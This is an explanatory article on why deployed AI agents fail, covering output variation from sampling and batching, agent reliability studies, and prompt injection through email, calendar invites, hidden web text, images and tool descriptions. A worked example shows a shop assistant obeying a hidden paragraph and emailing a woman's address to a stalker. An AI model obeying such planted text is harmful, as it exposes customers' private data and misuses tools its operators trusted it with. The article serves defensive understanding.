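# Failures of deployed AI systems caused by variable outputs and untrusted input

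## What changes when a language model goes into service

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of text pieces (tokens) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Companies build these models into products that answer customers, write software, search archives and handle paperwork. Before release, developers test such a product on examples they choose themselves. Two properties that mattered little before release become important once the product is in service. The same request can produce different answers at different times, and the product reads text written by strangers, some of them hostile. Either property can cause a failure without the other. A model whose output varies can occasionally refund the wrong order when nobody is attacking it, and an attacker can hijack a model that gives identical output every time.

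### How text becomes action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, handles tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Software first translates the text into integers, each standing for one token in the model's vocabulary. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred such passes.

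The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Suppose a model gives "three" a probability of 0.6 and "five" a probability of 0.3 after the words "Your refund will arrive within". With sampling at those odds, about three in ten customers will read "five". Run-to-run variation, meaning different outputs or actions from the same system on the same input, also has other sources.

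Everything the model reads before it answers is its context. Bolin describes the context in Codex as a list of items: the developer's instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on permissions, a description of the computer the assistant is working on, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role, and the roles rank in priority from system to developer, user, and assistant, but this ranking is only weakly enforced. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on Martin Fowler's software-engineering site, explains that the model receives one long document and generates a fitting continuation. A label such as "this is for information only" is more text in that document. It can make the model more likely to treat the labeled passage as information, but it cannot guarantee this.

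A language model on its own can only produce text. An agent is a language model in a loop with software that carries out the actions it requests. The model requests an action through a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. A call might search a database for a number or send a message to an address. The software executes the call with its own access rights, adds the result to the model's context, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that hundreds of tool calls can precede that message.

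Two details of this loop affect what can go wrong, namely how long text stays in the context and what determines the next step. In Codex, the software sends the whole conversation again at each step, with the new material at the end, so a sentence that entered at step two is normally still in the model's input at step forty. The software replaces the history with a shorter version only when the context nears its maximum length (the context window). As for the next step, Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in code. If the programmer of a workflow puts a check before a refund, the refund can only happen after the check, whereas in an agent the model's output determines whether the check happens, unless the surrounding software requires it.

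### A shop's email assistant

A small online shop might put an agent in charge of its customer-service mailbox, where it reads incoming email, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies. Anthropic lists customer support, with access to order histories and the power to issue refunds, as one of two especially promising uses among its customers, and reports that several companies charge only for the cases their agents resolve.

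A customer writes that a mug arrived broken and gives the order number. The software places the email in the model's context, below the shop's refund policy and the descriptions of three tools. The model first outputs a tool call to look up the order. The software queries the order database and appends the result, which shows one $18 mug delivered on Tuesday. The model then outputs a call to the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The software passes this to the payment company and appends the confirmation. Next, the model calls the email tool with a short apology, the software sends it, and the model writes a closing note for the shop's records. In under a minute, the assistant has issued a refund and emailed a customer in the shop's name, and no employee has reviewed either action.

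The shop's staff are the users of this system, but most of the text in its context comes from customers, who are not users. More people can add text to the context than the shop's owner might expect.

| Who writes | What reaches the context |
|---|---|
| The developer | Instructions, refund policy, descriptions of the tools |
| The shop's staff | Standing requests, internal notes on orders |
| Anyone who knows the shop's email address | Subject line, message, attachments, images, quoted earlier messages |
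| Anyone who places an order | Name, delivery note and gift message, which the order lookup returns |
| Delivery and payment companies | Tracking updates, confirmations, error messages |
| The model | Its own earlier text and tool calls |

Untrusted input is any text or image in the context that someone other than the developer or a user could have written. The emails are therefore untrusted, and so is the gift message in the shop's own database, because a stranger typed it at checkout. *Agentic AI and Security* describes the same problem at a real company, where support tickets from the public were automatically added to the internal task tracker, Jira. An employee who asked a model about internal tasks was also giving it text written by members of the public.

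The assistant can read any customer's name, address and purchases, send email to any address, and pay out money. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, since an attacker who controls the content can then try to have the data sent out. The shop's assistant has all three. The refund tool adds a danger that the trifecta does not cover, because a thief can seek a refund without obtaining anyone's data.

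### Development and service

While building the assistant, the developer collects perhaps 200 old emails, runs each a few times and reads the results. The refund tool at this stage is a stand-in that returns "refund issued" without issuing a refund. Testing like this can catch faults, and Anthropic advises doing it extensively in closed-off environments. While preparing a programming agent, Anthropic's engineers saw the model make mistakes with file locations after the agent had moved to another folder. They could find this fault because it appeared in their own examples, and they fixed it by changing the tool to require the full location every time.

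The first difference in service is the inputs. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists what a system meets after the demonstration stage: inputs whose mix shifts over time, vague or noisy instructions, tools that respond late, and an environment that keeps changing. The shop's 200 emails include no message in a language new to the shop, no photograph of a handwritten complaint, and no message from a customer angry about three orders at once. Vinay, a security researcher at Microsoft, synthesizes earlier studies, so the list shows where problems come from but not how often they occur.

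A системa in service also runs far more often than it did in testing. At 400 emails a day, a fault that affects one email in 5,000 will occur about 29 times a year, but 200 trials would most likely never show it. Inspection beforehand also reveals less than it does with conventional software. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that ordinary program behavior is a fixed artifact that a reviewer can scan and approve, whereas an agent generates its behavior anew at each run. He is right about the model's choices but overstates the point a little, since the tools and permissions around the model are ordinary software that a reviewer can inspect.

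The tools change as well. The stand-in for the refund tool always answered immediately. The payment company's real service sometimes takes a minute or returns an error, and an assistant that receives no confirmation might issue the refund again. Because the credentials are now real, the second refund costs the shop money. A developer also cannot assume that restrictions on one tool apply to another. In Codex, according to Bolin, the limits on files and network access cover only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

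The system also changes after release. Vinay cites studies in which a new model version, or a change in the settings used to run the model, disrupted behavior that had been stable. A company that pays for every token may switch to a smaller model or a shorter context to save money. It may therefore be relying on test results for a system it no longer runs.

The last difference is that people may attack the system. Nobody on the development team was trying to steal from the shop, but once the assistant is in service, anyone with an email account can try, as often as they like and at almost no cost. An adaptive attacker observes how the system responds and revises the attack, and can learn even from a polite refusal.

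### Three kinds of failure and the OWASP lists

An attacker can hijack a shop's AI assistant with an email that looks like a complaint but contains a line telling the assistant to refund the sender's last ten orders. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction is called a prompt injection. Tool misuse is a harmful action through a tool that the agent had permission to use, whether or not an attacker caused it. For example, when two customers share a surname, the assistant might pick the wrong order and refund someone who never asked for it. Faulty output can also pass to other systems. If the assistant records a return that never happened, the stock program may count a mug that doesn't exist, and the website may sell it. One incident may involve all three problems, as when a hijacked assistant misuses the refund tool and leaves false entries in the accounts.

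Security practitioners also catalog such failures. The best-known catalogs come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. It published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 and a new edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications in August 2026, and both apply to the shop's assistant. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the language-model list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor that has tools and memory and whose actions have consequences.

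| Failure | Agentic list, with position | Language-model list, with position |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked instructions | Agent Goal Hijack (1) | Prompt Injection (1) |
| Tool misuse | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (2) | Excessive Agency (3) |
| Faulty output passed on | Memory and Context Poisoning (6), Cascading Failures (8) | Misinformation (7), Improper Output Handling (10) |

Some of the listed risks fit only loosely. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes excessive agency as a system having more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. This makes tool misuse worse, but an organization can run such a system for years without an incident. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes memory poisoning as an attacker tampering with stored material, while cascading failures include unintentional errors that spread from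 one agent to others. Both lists also contain other kinds of risk, such as compromised software suppliers.

The positions mostly rank what experts worry about, rather than how often things go wrong. For the agentic list, OWASP (2025) describes more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organizations and technology providers, and a review board that included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. It describes no count of incidents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name real examples for six of the ten entries. Cascading failures is among the four without one. A named example proves that a failure can happen, but it is weak evidence of how likely the failure is.

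ReversingLabs, which interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson, reports that for the 2026 language-model list the project team gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The team used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 incidents that had enough detail. The incident data determined a quarter of each entry's ranking, and a vote among practitioners determined the rest. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data would not override it.

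The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on two of the failures that concern the shop. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful hijacks were rare, or if victims didn't notice or report them. Misinformation is false or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person or another program. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. With the vote weighted three times as heavily as the data, it came seventh.

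Even the incident record includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported. Nobody knows how many emails, searches and refunds went through without trouble in the same period. A shop owner cannot work out from either list how likely the assistant is to fail next month.

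## Why the same input gives different outputs

At every step, a language model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The denominator sums over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to one. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, so the most likely token gets a larger share of the probability. A temperature above 1 narrows those gaps.

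If only three tokens can follow the earlier example, "Your refund will arrive within", their scores might be 1.79 for "three", 1.10 for "five" and 0 for "ten". At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives the earlier probabilities of 0.6 for "three" and 0.3 for "five", and 0.1 for "ten". A different temperature would give different probabilities from the same scores.

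| Temperature | "three" | "five" | "ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

If the shop's policy is three days, the model gives four customers in ten the wrong answer at a temperature of 1, and about two in ten at a temperature of 0.5. Small chances also add up over a long text. If each token has a 1% chance of differing from the most likely choice, a 300-token email has about a 95% chance of containing at least one that differs, although most will be harmless synonyms.

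At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead. In practice, the same email often still gets different replies, even though computing the scores involves no randomness and should lead to the same reply every time.

### Rounding, server load and near-ties

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point format, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a three-digit format, in which 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250. Because of the rounding, the order of additions can change the total. In the same format, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding a second 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1230 plus 8 rounds to 1240. When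 the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

A model's scores come from an enormous number of such additions, but this only explains varying output if something changes the order from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that the order changes because graphics chips do many calculations in parallel and may add up partial results in whatever order they finish. Its engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip and got the same result to the last bit. The operations that a model uses to generate text do not depend on which part of the chip finishes first, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same answers.

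A server processes requests from many customers together, in a batch, because this makes better use of the chip, and the size of the batch varies with the number of requests. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can work through whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions. The shop's email can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at three in the morning, depending on how many other customers are using the server. According to the lab, varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying output at temperature zero, and it affects models on other kinds of processor too.

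Most of these differences have no effect. If "three" scores 0.69 higher than "five", a change in the fifth decimal place doesn't alter their order. But when two tokens are almost tied, the same change can reverse their order. The software then appends a different token, and the model continues from a different text, so its later scores can differ by far more than a rounding error.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are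 true, so this first difference was harmless, but the same mechanism can change an amount of money or an order number.

To fix this, the lab rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that they add in the same order at every batch size, even where another order would be faster. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten software was slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model on one chip, producing 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after one part of the fix was improved.

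Other developers soon reported a smaller slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the makers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers, built the lab's method into it. They report an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with the lab's 62%, although the two figures come from different workloads. In their tests on a small model, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs with the ordinary settings and only one with the deterministic setting. They also made random sampling repeatable by using a seed, a number that determines the sequence of "random" draws. The same request with the same seed therefore gives the same text even at a temperature above zero.

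The first version of SGLang's deterministic mode did not cover mixture-of-experts models, a common type of large model in which only some parts of the network process each token. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) lists two newer methods for removing variation caused by batching, LLM-42 and CoRun. A business that rents a model from a provider can benefit only if the provider runs such a method. Even then, a different chip or software version may produce different numbers.

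### Model updates

After an update, the same input gives a different output simply because it reaches a different model. A shop that rents its model may keep using the same product name while the provider replaces the model or adjusts its settings. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, warn that providers update models often and that each update can alter an agent's reliability in ways that its accuracy score does not capture. They recommend automated tests to detect such changes before the new version goes into use, which customers can run only if they know there is a new version.

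An unannounced update is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Suppose the assistant used to approve a certain kind of refund in eight runs out of ten, and today it refuses one. That refusal is no evidence of an update, since the assistant already refused two in ten. Ten refusals in a row would be strong evidence, because the old system would produce them in only about one in ten million sets of ten runs. If the same input always produced the same output, a single changed reply to a saved test email would show that something in the system had changed.

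### Variation in agents

A flipped token may only change the wording of a chat reply, but in an agent it can change a tool call. The software then brings different material into the context, so two runs that began with the same input continue from different input. For example, a customer might email a shop to say that her order arrived broken, but forget to give the order number. In one run the shop's assistant searches by her email address and finds one order. In another it searches by her surname and finds three, two of them from other people, along with the gift messages those people typed. In the second run, the assistant has to choose between orders, and its context contains text written by strangers.

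*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured variation between runs of the same task, using 60,000 runs of programming agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The runs covered three models and two versions of the software around them. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and small early differences led to different strategies. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of each task the researchers counted. Considerable variation remained at temperature zero. If an agent's score rises by two points after a developer changes its instructions, the increase may therefore be due to chance.

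Results can vary much more between runs of a single task than they do when averaged over many tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary business software through its screens. On one task, one run reached the work in ERPNext, a program for managing a company's accounts and stock, before it stalled, while another run of the same model earned none of the 28 available points. Variation was greatest on tasks that involved several applications and least on simple operations in one application. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to the number of decisions, because more decisions give an early difference more chances to compound. This fits the pattern, but tasks with several applications are also harder, so the number of decisions may not be the only cause.

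### Success in any run and success in every run

A single success rate conceals how an agent behaves when it repeats a task. Researchers therefore use two further measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

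For a task that an agent solves 80% of the time, the two measures quickly move apart.

| Number of runs | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 10 | more than 99.99% | 10.7% |

Pass@k suits work where someone can check several results and keep a good one. A programmer can let an agent write five versions of a function, run the tests on each and discard the four that fail. The shop cannot do this with refunds, because each run pays out money before anyone has compared it with an alternative. If five customers send the same kind of complaint, the assistant has about a one in three chance of treating all of them correctly. Pass@k also suits attackers, who need only one success among many attempts.

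These figures hold for one task with a fixed chance of success. An average of 80% over many tasks can come from different kinds of agents. One agent might solve every kind of email 80% of the time, while another might always solve 80 kinds out of 100 and always fail on the other 20. The first agent's score for succeeding in all five runs falls to 33%, but the second agent's stays at 80%. The shop could also find the 20 kinds that the second agent fails on and send those emails to an employee, which it couldn't do with the first agent because that agent sometimes fails on every kind.

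### How consistent current agents are

To measure this difference, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up bookings, changes them and issues refunds. A run succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

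Each agent attempted every task five times. The temperature was zero wherever users could set it. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not offer that choice, so they ran at their providers' default settings. The researchers then computed a score for outcome consistency:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(2\hat{p}_t-1\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task $t$. A task contributes 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and only 0.04 if three succeed. An airline agent that approved a valid refund request three times and denied it twice would therefore score 0.04 on that task. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the formula is only useful alongside a measure of accuracy. With only five runs, it also tends to overstate consistency somewhat.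 A task with a 50% chance of success should score zero, but its expected score is 0.2 because the share of successes in five runs varies by chance.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order of the actions varied more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because more capable models have more ways to solve a problem. The paper's combined reliability score, which also includes sensitivity to disturbances and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, rose only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the GAIA questions.

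The researchers set the temperature to zero to isolate sources of variation other than sampling, such as batch size. They did not fully succeed, because the reasoning models still sampled, GAIA agents read web pages that may change between runs, and a simulated customer can phrase a reply differently. The results are good evidence that whole agents behave inconsistently, but they do not show how much of the inconsistency comes from arithmetic. They also cover only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each. Deployed agents could be more inconsistent, since many products use a temperature above zero.

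Until AI agents are much closer to perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on a known set of tasks or on any task. Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that reliability will take care of itself as models improve. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their reply is sound, although it doesn't establish how quickly rising accuracy will shrink the problem in narrow jobs such as simple refunds.

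The same study also tested reworded requests. For each task, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote five versions with the same meaning in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One question about the population of a capital city became a hurried note ending in "latest census pls". The researchers divided the accuracy on the reworded tasks by the accuracy on the originals. Most of the advanced models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several models lost a good deal on GAIA. A reworded question can lead an agent to run a different web search, which may change everything it reads afterwards, whereas the airline's tools leave fewer ways to go wrong.

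Models coped better with technical faults than with reworded requests. The researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, through timeouts, server errors and similar problems, and most agents recovered. This surprised them, since a failed tool seems more disruptive than an informal sentence. Part of the gap may exist because GPT-4o's rewordings went through only a light automatic filter for formatting and length, so a few may have changed the meaning of the task. Still, a shop's customers do write in fragments and abbreviations, and its developer cannot assume that an assistant that handles one phrasing correctly will handle another.

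The study excludes deliberate attacks, so all the variation it found came from repeated runs, natural rewording and accidental faults. Removing every hostile email from the shop's mailbox would therefore not make the assistant consistent. A good score in the study is also no evidence that an agent resists attack, because an agent could treat all honest customers alike and still obey every malicious email.

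### Which parts of a tool call vary

An agent may vary in which tools it calls, what it passes to them, or what it finally writes to the user. Yagubyan (2026) measured these separately in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* He gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email or finding a free hour in a calendar. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation had to come from the models. Each model attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,140 runs.

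To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted how many insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one sequence of tool names into the other, and converted the count into a similarity between 0 and 1, which averaged 0.87. He also calculated what share of the arguments (the details passed to a tool, such as a date or a search phrase) two runs had in common at each step, which averaged 0.69. The final messages were word-for-word identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. A test that checks for an exact sentence will therefore usually fail, even when the agent has done the job correctly.

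Arguments were less consistent when requests were vague, as customers' messages to a shop usually are. Their consistency was 0.52 for instructions such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 for well-specified tasks.

Runs failed more often when the model's choice of tools varied. Where a model's tool sequences were most alike, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% where they were least alike. Yagubyan found no such relationship for arguments and concludes that variation in them is benign. That holds for many of his examples, since it rarely matters whether a search uses "Alice" or "alice". But it does matter for a refund tool, where the amount and the order number are arguments and a single wrong digit costs money. The study also checked correctness by matching expected patterns rather than using human judges.

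Yagubyan also reports that 60% of first differences appeared in the first two steps, and he suggests monitoring those steps. The much larger study of programming agents also found early divergence, but Yagubyan's figure is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Many of his office tasks needed only two or three tool calls, so there were few later steps in which a first difference could appear. The work is a preprint by a single researcher, with three or four tasks in each category. Its models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current, so the exact values may not apply to newer agents. The distinction it draws between tools, arguments and wording is still useful for deciding what to check.

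### What repeatable output is good for

LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Suppose the shop's assistant refunds the wrong order. With ordinary settings, the developer may replay the email ten times and see ten correct refunds, without learning what went wrong. If the developer uses deterministic inference with the original seed and a record of the full context, the error comes back. The developer can then change the description of the refund tool, replay the case and see whether the change has any effect. The record has to include what the tools returned, since the order database will have changed.

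Making a model's output repeatable does not make it correct, and a repeated error can be worse for the shop than an occasional one. If the model scores "five" above the correct "three" in the sentence about refunds, always choosing the most likely token gives every customer the wrong number of days, while sampling would give some of them the right one. A fixed seed does not make the correct answer more likely either, since it only makes the software repeat whichever draw that seed produces. Repeatability also applies only to identical input. Two customers with the same complaint will write different emails, and Rabanser and colleagues found a sensitivity to rewording that would remain even if the arithmetic were perfectly stable.

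Some variation is harmless or useful. Someone who uses a model to collect ideas for a product name wants different answers on different days. Mandl and colleagues argue that developers of controlled processes should ask which differences carry over to the next step, and pay less attention to whether two outputs match. Two programs can satisfy the same requirement with different code, and two runs of the shop's assistant can look up an order in different ways and issue the same correct refund. Mandl and colleagues propose letting the model's work vary within limits and checking the result against fixed conditions before it takes effect. Their paper is conceptual and does not test how many errors such checks would catch.

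Deterministic inference does not stop prompt injection. If the shop's assistant gave identical output for identical context, an attacker could rely on a successful attack working again whenever the same context recurred.

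## How text from strangers becomes an instruction

The model receives the shop's refund policy, the tool descriptions and the customer's message as a single sequence of tokens, and the labels that separate them are also tokens. It computes the probabilities for the next token from the whole sequence, and no step in this computation stops a sentence in the customer's message from making a refund call more likely.

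Developers train their models to favor instructions from the developer and the user over instructions that appear elsewhere. This training creates a tendency that can fail, whereas a rule in ordinary software applies every time. The model also should not ignore every request in an email. If a customer writes "please send the replacement to my office", the shop wants its assistant to follow that instruction, even though it comes from a stranger. The model has to judge from the text which requests a customer is entitled to make, and an attacker can choose words that influence this judgment.

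### The comparison with SQL injection

Most programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Many early websites built these commands by pasting a visitor's words into them. For example, a shop's website might look up orders by placing the visitor's surname between quotation marks in a fixed command. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor could type a quotation mark in the surname box to end the surname early, then add a command that the database would execute.

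Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries. The program first sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the surname separately. It only fills the slot, so no character in it can change the structure. If a visitor types a command in the surname box, the database looks for a customer with that text as a surname and finds none.

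Willison recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, naming it after SQL injection because both attacks mix trusted and untrusted text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now warns against the comparison. David C, one of its technical directors, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a database treats commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them apart. A language model has no equivalent separation, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He therefore thinks a complete fix may never come, and he worries that people with experience in web security will expect one.

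He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do what they have no authority to do themselves. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He thinks an organization should assume that an attacker may succeed and limit what the system can do. If the organization cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it should consider not using a language model for the job.

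The argument is strong for a model on its own, because it follows from how the model produces text. It is less certain as a forecast about future designs, and David C words it cautiously. He still thinks the analogy with SQL injection holds in one respect. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protection. Breaches continued for years before safe methods became the default. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

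### How the text gets in

An attacker can inject a prompt directly, by typing an instruction into the system, or indirectly, by leaving it in material that someone else's model will read. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one test on a search application built around GPT-4, they placed one instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and another in the result of a particular search, so that a short passage on one page could lead the model to further instructions elsewhere. Another injection worked even though they had encoded it as letters and digits that a person could not read at a glance.

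Email is the easiest way for an attacker to get text to an assistant, because anyone who knows an address can write to it. Calendar invitations work similarly. *Notes from Underground*, an account of criminal forums by the security company Proofpoint, shows an invitation that was added to the recipient's calendar automatically, before the recipient had accepted it. An assistant that summarizes the day's meetings would then read the attacker's text as part of the agenda.

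Attackers can put instructions in web comments, product reviews and advertisements, as well as on their own pages. They often hide the text from people while leaving it readable to software. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) lists text shrunk to a single pixel, text in a nearly transparent color, and instructions in a page's metadata. The same methods work in files. David C gives the example of a CV containing a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview.

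Programming agents read code repositories, where strangers can often post bug reports and suggest changes. Willison describes an attack on a tool that connects agents to the code-hosting site GitHub, in which a bug report in a public project could lead an agent to read the user's private projects and publish what it found. NVIDIA researchers showed in August 2025 that an attacker could get programming agents to run commands on a developer's computer by planting text where the agents would find it.

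Tool results carry text from strangers into systems that look internal. In the task tracker that imported public support tickets, an attacker's ticket could ask the model to find login credentials and copy them into a public comment, according to *Agentic AI and Security*. Tool descriptions are a separate channel because they are in the context from the start. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attacker can put instructions in the tools a model uses as well as in its data. Anyone who connects a tool from an unknown supplier lets that supplier write part of the context. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found thousands of outright malicious AI tools in public repositories. That count does not measure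 prompt injection, because a malicious tool can also do harm as ordinary software.

Images can carry instructions to any model that can read them. Greshake and colleagues used an instruction in a picture to make LLaVA, an early model for text and images, misclassify the picture. *Agentic AI and Security* describes a 2025 demonstration by the browser company Brave in which an image contained text too faint for people to notice. Two AI browsers read the text and treated it as instructions.

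### One email through the shop's assistant

Suppose a man wants to know where a former partner now lives, and knows she buys from the shop. He places a small order, then emails to ask why it is late. Most of the email is an ordinary complaint, but he adds a paragraph in white text on a white background that resembles an internal note on how to complete the inquiry. It says the reply should include the delivery details of a second order, which it identifies by the woman's surname.

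The software removes the formatting before it places the email in the context, so the white paragraph becomes ordinary text. The model first requests a lookup of the man's own order, and the software returns a tracking update. The model then requests a lookup by the woman's surname. The software allows this because the shop built the tool to search by surname for customers who forget their order numbers. The woman's name, address and purchases are now in the context.

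Next, the model calls the email tool to send a reply containing an apology for the delay, the parcel's expected arrival date and the woman's address. The software sends every reply to the person who wrote, so this one goes to the man. Finally, the model notes in the shop's records that it answered a question about a late delivery.

Every tool worked as its programmer intended, with valid arguments and real access rights, so there is no error message. The model could have ignored the paragraph. But because its output varies, an email that fails once might succeed later, and the man loses nothing by sending it again.

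### The three conditions for data theft

Data theft requires all three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out). Without access to customer records, the assistant would have had no address to reveal. If it had read only text from the shop's staff, the man's text would not have reached it. If it could only have drafted notes for employees, the address would have stayed in the shop unless an employee passed it on. Willison points out that data can also reach an attacker without email, when the assistant loads an image from the web or shows a link that the user clicks.

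Attackers have other aims besides theft, and for many of them two of the three conditions are unnecessary.

| Harm | Private data needed? | Way to send data out needed? | What the attacker relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger obtains a customer's address | Yes | Yes | Order lookup and outgoing email |
| The shop refunds orders that were in perfect condition | No | No | Refund tool |
| A programming agent deletes its user's files | No | No | Permission to run commands |
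| A browser agent buys something the user did not want | No | No | A shopping account with a saved card |
| A recruiter interviews the wrong applicant | No | No | A recruiter who trusts the model's score |

Untrusted content is the only one of Willison's conditions that all five harms require. The recruiter's model doesn't need a tool, because a person acts on its output. Willison presents his conditions as a warning about data theft, and a developer who uses them as a general safety test could approve a dangerous system. He also quotes a broader principle from a paper on agent design: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with consequences. This principle covers the refunds and the deleted files as well as the stolen address.

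### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions by searching their emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data from it with a single email, an attack they named EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack mainly from Aim Security's disclosures. The attacker needed no account at the victim's organization and could potentially reach the victim's email and any file the victim could open, because Copilot could read all of it.

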